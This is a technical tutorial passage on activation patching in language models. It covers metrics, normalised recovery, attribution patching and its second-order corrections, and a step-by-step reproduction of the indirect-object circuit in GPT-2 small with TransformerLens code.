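In a later test on Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues compared noise with replacing the trigger with random common words such as "the" and "of", which are ordinary tokens but don't form a matched prompt. Under noise, the model produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in six of ten test cases. When they restored the residual stream at the last position in layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. In layer 3, recovery was 1% under noise and 47% with common words. They attribute the gap to noise garbling the trigger positions so badly that heads in layers 4 to 7 can't finish assembling the signal, even when the last position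 is clean.

They conclude that the circuit's structure doesn't depend on the kind of corruption. The evidence supports this for the later layers. But 47% is already recovered at layer 3, so the steep rise they place around layers 4 and 5 may partly reflect the noise.

### Patching windows of layers

Zhang and Nanda also tested restoring several adjacent MLPs together. They compared the effect of patching each window jointly with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. When they used noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, as in the original causal tracing experiments, the highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five and 1.59 times for windows of ten. Across all their settings, joint patching typically raised the peak by at least 20%.

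They suggest two reasons. The layers in a window may compute something together that none can compute alone. Alternatively, a joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing through the window, whereas a single-layer patch leaves the neighbouring MLPs corrupted. In either case, the layers would behave like the AND gate, where denoising A and B separately gives 0 + 0 but denoising them together gives 1.

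A strong result for a window is therefore evidence about the whole window and doesn't show that the layer at its centre matters most. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten layers, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. When Zhang and Nanda patched single MLPs in the same model, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are too small to see.

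## Measuring the effect and mapping it across the model

Each run produces about 50,000 logits at the final position. To measure a patch's effect, a researcher has to reduce these to one number, and the choice of metric affects which components look important.

### Five metrics

In the table, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_w$ are the logits of the correct answer and of a chosen wrong one, $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $P$ is the full distribution over next tokens.

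| Metric | Definition | Hypothesis it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell_c - \ell_w$ | The component helps the model choose between two answers |
| Log-probability | $\log p_c$ | The component favours the correct answer over everything else |
| Probability | $p_c$ | The component changes how often the model would output the answer |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $\ell_c$ is the highest logit | These components are enough to get the answer right |
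| KL divergence | $\sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)}$ | These components reproduce the model's whole output |

KL divergence is zero when the output distribution matches the clean run's and grows as the two differ more. Zhang and Nanda use it to measure the effect of a denoising patch by subtracting the patched run's divergence from the corrupted run's.

The code below computes all the metrics for one prompt:

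```python
def metrics(logits, clean_logits):
    lp  = logits[0, -1].log_softmax(-1)
    ref = clean_logits[0, -1].log_softmax(-1)
    return {
        "logit_diff": (lp[mary] - lp[john]).item(),
        "logprob": lp[mary].item(),
        "prob": lp[mary].exp().item(),
        "correct": (lp.argmax() == mary).item(),
        "kl": (ref.exp() * (ref - lp)).sum().item(),
    }
```

The first entry uses log-probabilities, which give the same difference as the raw logits.

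Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several metrics for every patch, since computing them takes almost no time compared with the run itself. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. A metric can also measure something inside the model. For example, to find the heads that control a name mover, a researcher can measure the name mover's attention to "Mary" after each patch.

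### Normalised recovery

A rise of 1.5 in the logit difference means little without knowing how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were. Researchers therefore usually report

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $D$ is the logit difference or another metric. Suppose the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run scores −2, so the gap is 6.

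| Patched run | Recovery | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | The patch did nothing |
| 1 | 0.5 | The patch closed half the gap |
| 4 | 1 | The patch restored the clean score |
| 5.2 | 1.2 | The patched run favours the clean answer more than the clean run does |
| −2.9 | −0.15 | The patch moved the output further from the clean answer |

A value above 1 can arise when a patch restores a component that supports the clean answer while another component, which normally suppresses that answer, keeps its corrupted value. A value below 0 can mean that the patched component suppresses the clean answer, or that its clean output is incompatible with the corrupted activations around it.

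Values above 1 and below 0 both occur in practice. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how two language models answer multiple-choice questions in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, using the same formula but with the logit of the clean answer in place of the logit difference. Patching a small part of the residual stream at the bracket just before the answer letter gave values above 1. Patching a single direction at the line breaks after the options gave an average of −0.281 in one condition. A single logit is less reliable than a logit difference, because a shift common to all the logits changes the single logit but leaves the difference the same.

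Averaging the ratios from individual prompts can give too much weight to prompts with small gaps. Suppose a patch recovers 3 on a prompt where the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 6, and 0.3 on a prompt where the gap is 0.1. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, with a mean of 1.75, although the second prompt hardly distinguishes the two runs. Dividing the average change by the average gap gives 0.54, which is a fairer summary.

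The same formula works for noising, but a noising patch that has no effect scores 1, and one that breaks the behaviour completely scores 0.

### Why probability distorts effects

If a patch adds $\Delta$ to the logit of the correct answer and leaves the other logits alone, the answer's probability changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a patch that adds 2 to the logit from three different starting points.

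| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | +0.6 points | +1.99 | +2 |
| 30% | 76.0% | +46.0 points | +0.93 | +2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 points | +0.01 | +2 |

The component does the same thing in all three rows, but its effect on probability varies by a factor of more than 70. Log-probability reflects the component's effect well when the answer is unlikely, but barely changes when the answer is nearly certain. Averaging over prompts makes the problem with probability worse, because prompts that start in the middle of the range dominate the average.

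The logit difference avoids this because, apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of the residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads output.

Accuracy changes only when a patch changes the model's top answer. If the correct answer trails by 3 logits and four heads each add 1, patching any one of them alone leaves accuracy at zero. If it trails by only 0.5, any one of them looks sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and was insensitive to changes elsewhere. Its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished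 hypothesis, since it measures whether the model gets the answer right.

The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, then divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 with probability but 0.77 with logit difference, which made the middle tokens look more important. Meng and colleagues measured probability when they concluded that models retrieve facts at the last subject token.

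### Components that lower the right answer

Some components consistently make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), and called them negative name movers.

Measuring effects in probability can miss these heads because probability can't go below zero. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by swapping the repeated name, the original answer's average probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The average effect across all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. To count as detected, a head had to reach −0.027, two standard deviations below that average, which meant removing nearly all of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected.

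The same head stood out in logit difference, which has no lower limit. Corrupting the prompts with noise made it stand out in probability too, because the answer then kept a probability of 0.13 and could drop further. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the answer's probability to 0.0005. Probability then revealed neither negative head, but logit difference still could.

Negative heads also make recovery scores hard to interpret when a researcher keeps some components and removes the rest. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the logit difference and two heads each subtract 2, for a total of 4. Keeping just two of the positive heads also gives 4, so recovery is 100% with four of the six heads missing. Keeping all four positive heads and removing the negative ones gives 8, or 200%. KL divergence would penalise the second case because it rises whenever the output differs from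 the clean run. It may miss the first, where the logit difference between the two names matches the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the problem as unsolved.

### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference rises when the correct answer's logit goes up or when the wrong answer's logit goes down. In a corrupted run, the model usually strongly favours the wrong answer, so almost any disruption will lower that answer's logit.

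Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" a probability of 60% and "Mary" 3%, and the clean run gives the reverse. The logit differences are about −3 and +3. A patch then disrupts the model so that "John" falls to 8% and "Mary" to 2%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The new logit difference is $\ln(2/8) \approx -1.39$, which gives a recovery of 0.27. The patch appears to have restored over a quarter of the behaviour, even though the correct answer, "Mary", has become less likely.

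Checking each name's log-probability separately shows whether the patch raised "Mary" or only lowered "John". A drop in "John" alone may still be a real finding, since some heads suppress the repeated name, but it isn't evidence that the component supplies "Mary".

The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally. This helps when testing a hypothesis about which name the model predicts, because heads that promote names in general don't change the result. Log-probability is better for testing a hypothesis about why the model predicts a name at all, because the logit difference would miss those heads.

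### Sweeping over every component

A sweep repeats the patched run for every component of a given kind. The code below patches each head's output at all positions and stores its recovery:

```python
ld_clean, ld_corr = logit_diff(clean_logits), logit_diff(corrupted_logits)
effects = torch.zeros(12, 12)

for layer in range(12):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
    for head in range(12):
        def fn(z, hook):
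            z = z.clone()
            z[:, :, head] = clean_cache[name][:, :, head]
            return z
        out = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(name, fn)])
        effects[layer, head] = (logit_diff(out) - ld_corr) / (ld_clean - ld_corr)
```

Researchers usually plot the result as a grid of layers against heads, with one colour for positive effects and another for negative ones. The ready-made functions in TransformerLens return the same grid, or one with an extra axis for position. They take the metric as an argument, so researchers can repeat a sweep with a different metric by changing one function.

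The 144 values need not add up to 1, because each comes from a separate run with only one head patched. Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations is only a rough guide. If the effects were normally distributed noise, six or seven of the 144 heads would still pass it, and one very large effect can raise the standard deviation enough that moderate effects miss the cut-off.

Patching each attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per prompt. Patching each head separately at each of 15 token positions takes 2,160 runs per prompt, or 216,000 over 100 prompts. Batching the prompts saves time but not computation. The model also has 36,864 MLP neurons, so patching each neuron at each position would take 552,960 runs for a single prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons, and each run takes far more computation.

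### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed a cheaper method in 2023. Let $M(a)$ be the metric in the corrupted run, treated as a function of one component's activation $a$. A denoising patch changes $a$ by $\delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}$, so its exact effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

A Taylor expansion around the corrupted activation gives

$$M(a + \delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

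where $\nabla M(a)$ is the gradient (how fast the metric changes with each number in $a$) and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

This saves so much computation because one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. The researcher needs the two cached runs and a forward and backward pass on the corrupted prompt. The amount of computation is about the same for 144 heads as for half a million neurons.

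```python
shift = {}

def add_zero(name):
    def fn(z, hook):
        shift[name] = torch.zeros_like(z, requires_grad=True)
        return z + shift[name]
    return name, fn

names = [f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z" for l in range(12)]
with torch.enable_grad():
    out = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[add_zero(n) for n in names])
    (out[0, -1, mary] - out[0, -1, john]).backward()

estimate = torch.stack([
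    ((clean_cache[n] - corrupted_cache[n]) * shift[n].grad).sum(dim=(0, 1, 3))
    for n in names
])   # [12 layers, 12 heads]
```

Each hook adds a tensor of zeros, which leaves the run unchanged, so that PyTorch can compute gradients with respect to that tensor. Dividing `estimate` by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts it on the same scale as `effects`.

Two of the five metrics can have a zero gradient, which makes the first-order estimate zero for every component. Accuracy changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. KL divergence fails for noising because the gradient is taken at the clean output, where the divergence is at its minimum.

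### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the metric changes at its initial rate all the way from $a$ to $a + \delta$. Suppose a component affects the logit difference only by changing where one later head attends. That head splits its attention between two names, and its weight on "Mary" is $w = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the attention score for "Mary" minus the score for the other name. The head adds $3w$ to the logit difference, and the patch changes $s$ from −4 to 4.

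The exact effect is 2.89, because the weight rises from 0.02 to 0.98. But the softmax is nearly flat at $s = -4$, where the gradient is only 0.053. Multiplying this gradient by the change of 8 in $s$ gives an estimate of 0.42, about a seventh of the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, rather than from the component's own non-linearity. For an MLP neuron with activation function $f$ and input $z$, the local version of the second-order term is $\frac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, which takes little compute. They compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network in three models. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors of more than 750%,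 far worse than no correction.

In GPT-2 small, for example, Zhang and Wang measured effects on the IOI task using the log-probability of the correct name. Exact patching gave head 4.11 an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have dropped it.

### The reliability score and the second-order correction

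Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the first term that attribution patching leaves out with the one it keeps:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score well below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example, the score is 3.9.

The correction adds the missing term:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

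The formula needs only the product $H\delta$, not the full Hessian, which would be enormous. To get this product, a researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result. This takes a second backward pass, and Zhang and Wang found that the whole procedure used about 2.8 times as much compute as attribution patching on GPT-2 small.

The correction raises the estimate from 0.42 to 2.06 for the attention example and from 0.174 to 0.404 for head 4.11, which moves that head up to 12th place. Dividing head 4.11's change of 0.230 by its original estimate of 0.174 gives a reliability score of 1.32.

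A single correction can overshoot or fall short if the patch is large. The multi-step version divides $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and reapplies the formula at the start of each. The error left after each step is proportional to the cube of the step's length, so the bound on the total error over $K$ steps is proportional to $1/K^2$. With four steps, the estimate in the attention example is 2.97, close to the true value of 2.89.

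The table gives Zhang and Wang's results for the five heads with the largest true effects. The errors are percentages of the range of true effects across heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, date ranges | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
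| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on some tasks but barely helps on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the patches were too large for it. The paper's main text reports reductions of 72–90% for attention heads, but these are reductions in the median error over all heads, which was already small (in GPT-2 small, it fell from 5.1% to 1.3%). The errors for the top five heads matter more to someone looking for a circuit.

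For neurons, how much correction helps attribution patching estimates depends on the hook point. Correcting estimates for a neuron's input, before the activation function, cut the median error by 56–67%. After the activation function, the estimates were already within about 4–6%, and the correction barely changed them. Attribution patching therefore needs less checking on `mlp.hook_post` than on `mlp.hook_pre`.

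### Screening, flagging and fixing

Zhang and Wang combine these tools into a procedure:

1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score is above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Apply the second-order correction to the flagged components, and keep the first-order estimates for the others.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting them all, using 28% of the compute. The 28% apparently excludes the compute for the score, which contains the same Hessian term as the correction, so computing the score already does the work of a single correction. Flagging components this way is more useful for deciding where to apply multi-step corrections or exact patches.

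Zhang and Wang also describe computing every component's correction from one joint product, which keeps the method fast on large models. Algebraically, component $i$'s share of that product is $\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with all the other components. Patching component $i$ alone involves only $H_{ii}$, so for a claim about one component, it is safer to compute that component's product separately.

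The score gives many false alarms when used to detect bad estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score worked much better when the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where it divides by a number close to zero.

### Other repairs

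Several other methods change how the gradient is computed or where it is taken:

- AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, repairs estimates that fail because the attention softmax is saturated or because positive and negative effects cancel.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$, so that a flat starting point no longer hides a large effect.
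- Relevance patching (RelP) replaces raw gradients with propagation coefficients, rules for passing credit backwards through the network, to make the scores more faithful.
- GIM changes the gradient through the softmax, which otherwise underestimates effects when attention shifts from one token to another.

In one comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured attention-head errors of 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with their own correction. They had to reimplement AtP* from its description. In their larger comparison, which scored only the top five heads, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on nearly every task. They note that GIM is meant to score connections between components rather than the components themselves.

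Integrated gradients should recover the exact effect of each head with enough steps, but it is slow because each head needs its own set of passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days on one GPU. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the method still had an error of 40.6% with 10 steps, almost the same as the multi-step correction. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, going from 10 steps to 35 didn't reduce the error at all. Perhaps the estimates and the exact patches differed in some way besides curvature, in which case correcting for curvature would not close the gap.

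### Confirming estimates with exact patches

A few exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B: the neurons with the largest estimates, and a random sample covering small and large estimates. They then shifted every remaining estimate by the median error in the random sample.

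This lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

But both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. On these tasks, running exact patches on the components with the largest estimates is enough to find the most important ones, if the aim isn't to measure all of them accurately. To bring the average error down to 1% by exact patching alone, Zhang and colleagues needed only 32 patches per layer for subject–verb agreement, but 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual completion.

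The shortlist should be longer than the number of components a researcher expects to find. Head 4.11 would have been missed with exact patches on only the top 20 heads, but not with the top 30. For the heads of GPT-2 small, it is simpler to run all 144 patches and skip the estimate. In larger models, attribution patching works well for choosing what to test, but an exact patch must confirm a component's estimated effect before it counts as a finding.

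## A complete test: name-copying heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is old and very small, but its circuit for the IOI task is probably the best documented in any language model, so a reader can compare each step of a test with published results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives this as one reason for using the task in 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5's description of the circuit. The description gets the main types of head right, but it credits Anthropic with work that Wang and colleagues did at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it lists head 5.8 (layer 5, head 8) instead of 5.5 as a typical induction head.

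Much of the code below adapts TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* to version 3 of the library. The demo is a notebook that retraces part of Wang and colleagues' analysis with quicker methods. The results at each step are the published ones.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

The hypothesis is that certain late-layer heads attend to the indirect object from the final "to" and copy its name to the output.

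There is a rival. As the TransformerLens notebook points out, a head at "to" can easily find names but can't easily count them, because a weight of 0.3 on each of two "John" tokens gives about the same result as 0.6 on one. It is easier to detect the repetition at the second "John", where a head only has to look for an earlier copy of the current token. Once that information reaches "to", the model could use it in two ways. It could gather both names at "to" and have an MLP delete the repeated one, or a head could avoid the repeated name and copy the other. The hypothesis is the second of these, and it makes six predictions:

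1. At "to", a few late heads add vectors that directly favour the right name, and the MLPs add little.
2. Those heads attend from "to" mainly to the indirect object, wherever it stands in the sentence.
3. They copy whatever name they attend to.
4. Replacing their output at "to" with their output on a prompt about other people lowers the logit difference.
5. Information about the repeated name reaches "to" before these heads run, and changing it redirects their attention.
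6. Removing all of these heads destroys the behaviour.

### Step 1: matched prompts and a baseline

The notebook uses four sentences, each in two versions that differ only in who gives the object away. All eight prompts have 15 tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token.

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
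model.enable_compatibility_mode()

templates = [
    ("When{} and{} went to the shops,{} gave the bag to", " John", " Mary"),
    ("When{} and{} went to the park,{} gave the ball to", " Tom", " James"),
    ("When{} and{} went to the shops,{} gave an apple to", " Dan", " Sid"),
    ("After{} and{} went to the park,{} gave a drink to", " Martin", " Amy"),
]
prompts, answers = [], []
for text, first, second in templates:
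    for giver, receiver in ((first, second), (second, first)):
        prompts.append(text.format(first, second, giver))
        answers.append([model.to_single_token(receiver), model.to_single_token(giver)])

assert {len(model.to_str_tokens(p)) for p in prompts} == {15}
answers = torch.tensor(answers)
clean = model.to_tokens(prompts)
corrupted = clean1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6      # swap the two versions of each sentence

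def score(logits):                               # mean logit difference
    pair = logits[:, -1].gather(1, answers)
    return (pair[:, 0] - pair[:, 1]).mean().item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
base, low = score(clean_logits), score(model(corrupted))
```

The mean logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. The two values differ only in sign because the corrupted set contains the same eight prompts in a different order. The clean value is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on 100,000 examples, though the logit difference varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

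| Names in the first clause | Logit difference when the first is correct | When the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| Tom, James | 2.71 | 3.80 |
| Dan, Sid | 1.72 | 5.28 |
| Martin, Amy | 2.60 | 5.77 |

The model does better in all four sentences when the answer is the second name. It may score the more recent name higher, or it may score "Mary", "James", "Sid" and "Amy" higher regardless of position. These prompts can't separate the two explanations because the names never change places in the first clause. Wang and colleagues' dataset avoids this problem by using both orders.

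### Step 2: direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output favours one answer over another, without any later component's help. It relies on the final residual stream being a sum. If $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head *h* in layer *l* at "to", and $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

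$$c^{l,h} = \frac{a^{l,h}\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole final stream at "to". Holding it at its value from the actual run makes the final normalisation linear, so the contributions add up. The formula also assumes the processed weights that compatibility mode provides.

```python
W_U = model.unembed.W_U                                   # [768, vocabulary]
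final = cache["blocks.11.hook_resid_post"][:, -1]         # [8, 768]
sigma = final.std(-1, unbiased=False, keepdim=True)
direction = (W_U[:, answers[:, 0]] - W_U[:, answers[:, 1]]).T / sigma

print(base, (final * direction).sum(-1).mean().item())    # should agree

direct = torch.stack([
    torch.einsum("bhd,hdm,bm->h",
                 cache[f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z"][:, -1], model.W_O[l], direction)
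    for l in range(12)
]) / len(clean)                                           # [12 layers, 12 heads]
```

The `print` line checks the arithmetic by projecting the whole stream, and the result in the notebook is 3.552 both ways. The two values match only on average, because the projection leaves out each name's fixed bias. These biases cancel over the eight prompts, where each name is the correct answer once and the wrong answer once.

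The logit lens applies the same projection to the stream after each layer to show when the answer appears. The stream at "to" doesn't favour the right name until layer 7. Nearly all of the final logit difference comes from attention in layer 9, and attention in layers 10 and 11 reduces it. The MLPs contribute little, which counts against the idea that an MLP deletes the repeated name.

Only a few of the 144 heads have large direct contributions. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 strongly favour the right name, and 10.7 and 11.10 strongly favour the wrong one. According to the notebook, 10.7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times as likely, a contribution of about −1.9. Several other heads have smaller effects in either direction.

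So the first prediction holds, but the method only identifies candidate heads. It decomposes a completed run, and it can't find heads that affect the answer only through later heads. A head that determines where head 9.9 attends could be essential and still score zero.

### Step 3: patching the stream, then the heads

The notebook next copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Before layer 0, the two runs differ only at the repeated name (index 10), and patching shows when that difference moves to "to" (index 14).

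```python
every = slice(None)

def recovery(name, index):
    def fn(x, hook):
        x = x.clone()
        x[index] = cache[name][index]
        return x
    out = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(name, fn)])
    return (score(out) - low) / (base - low)

stream = torch.tensor([[recovery(f"blocks.{l}.hook_resid_pre", (every, p))
                        for p in range(15)] for l in range(12)])

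def heads(point, index):
    return torch.tensor([[recovery(f"blocks.{l}.attn.{point}", index(h))
                          for h in range(12)] for l in range(12)])

output  = heads("hook_z",       lambda h: (every, every, h))
value   = heads("hook_v",       lambda h: (every, every, h))
pattern = heads("hook_pattern", lambda h: (every, h))
```

In the early layers, patching the stream at the repeated name restores almost the whole clean score, and patching it anywhere else does almost nothing. In layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the token "to". This fits the hypothesis, since heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the next layer.

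Patching whole attention layers shows the same pattern, with early layers mattering at the repeated name and later ones at "to". Most MLPs again have little effect, except the first, which matters at the repeated name. The notebook's explanation is that later layers get token information mainly from the first MLP's output, so this MLP works as an extension of the embedding on any task. It calls the evidence for this only suggestive.

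In the notebook, three groups of heads have large effects. Patching each head's values alone, or its attention pattern alone, then tests which of the two accounts for the effect.

| Heads | Where their output matters | What accounts for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | The repeated name | Attention pattern |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Values |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attention pattern |

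This split makes sense given the prompts. The first ten tokens are identical in both runs, so their values are too. The early and late heads read from the first clause, so only where they attend can differ. The middle heads attend to the repeated name in both runs, so their attention hardly changes, but the values they read do. Because the values at "John" and "Mary" never change, this experiment can't show whether the late heads copy names.

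Head 9.6 is missing from the notebook's list of important late heads, even though it had one of the two largest positive contributions in step 2. Because the prompts are mirrored, a head that contributed $c$ on average in the clean run in step 2 contributes $-c$ in the corrupted run. If no later component responds, patching that head should recover roughly $2c/7.1$, or $c/3.55$. A large $c$ with a small recovery suggests that later components cancel part of the head's effect, which is a reason to hold them fixed.

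### Step 4: what the late heads read and write

Two of the predictions need only the saved attention patterns and the weights:

```python
receiver_at = torch.tensor([4, 2] * 4)           # index of the right name in each prompt
names = cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_post"][:, [2, 4]]

for l, h in [(9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0)]:
    att = cache[f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_pattern"][torch.arange(8), h, -1, receiver_at]
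    top5 = (names @ model.W_V[l, h] @ model.W_O[l, h] @ W_U).topk(5).indices
    copied = (top5 == clean[:, [2, 4], None]).any(-1).float().mean()
    print(l, h, att.mean().item(), copied.item())
```

Wang and colleagues found that, at the token "to", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. They tested copying in two ways. In the first, which the code above follows, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. They counted the name as copied if it was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three heads copied the name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

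That test shows what the weights can do, but it uses the stream from layer 0 instead of the one these heads read. The second test used actual runs. Across 500 examples, the more a head attended to either name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. Both results support the prediction that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues called them name movers.

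For the causal test, they used path patching with prompts about three unrelated people. The code below changes one head's output at "to", holds every other head at its clean value and lets the MLPs respond:

```python
strangers = [t.format(" Peter", " Sarah", " Kevin")
             for t, _, _ in templates for _ in range(2)]
_, other = model.run_with_cache(model.to_tokens(strangers))

def hold_heads(senders):
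    def hold(layer):
        name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
        def fn(z, hook):
            z = cache[name].clone()
            for l, h in senders:
                if l == layer:
                    z[:, -1, h] = other[name][:, -1, h]
            return z
        return name, fn
    return [hold(layer) for layer in range(12)]

to_logits = torch.tensor([
    [score(model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=hold_heads([(l, h)]))) - base
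     for h in range(12)] for l in range(12)])
```

Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, as predicted, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. Head 9.6 therefore matters, although patching it didn't show this when the later heads' outputs could change in response.

### Tracing the name movers' attention

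The name movers still need some way to tell the two names apart. Their values mostly copy the input token, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at "to". Four stood out, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which are also the four middle heads from step 3. The code below patches all four together, but only along the paths to those queries:

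```python
inhibitors = [(7, 3), (7, 9), (8, 6), (8, 10)]
movers = [(9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0)]
queries = {}

def save_query(layer):
    def fn(q, hook):
        queries[layer] = q.clone()
    return f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_q", fn

def set_query(layer):
    def fn(q, hook):
        q = q.clone()
        for l, h in movers:
            if l == layer:
                q[:, -1, h] = queries[layer][:, -1, h]
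        return q
    return f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_q", fn

model.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=hold_heads(inhibitors) + [save_query(9), save_query(10)])
out = model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=[set_query(9), set_query(10)])
print(base, score(out))
```

This patch shifts the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John", as the fifth prediction requires. So in an ordinary run, these four heads steer the name movers' attention away from the subject, and Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Their attention from "to" puts an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John".

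The four heads' output could identify the repeated name by the word itself ("avoid John") or by its position ("avoid the position of the first John"). To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced that output with the heads' output on specially built prompts. For example, swapping the two names in the first clause reverses the position information but leaves the repeated word the same. The table gives the mean logit difference after each replacement.

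| Information about the word | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

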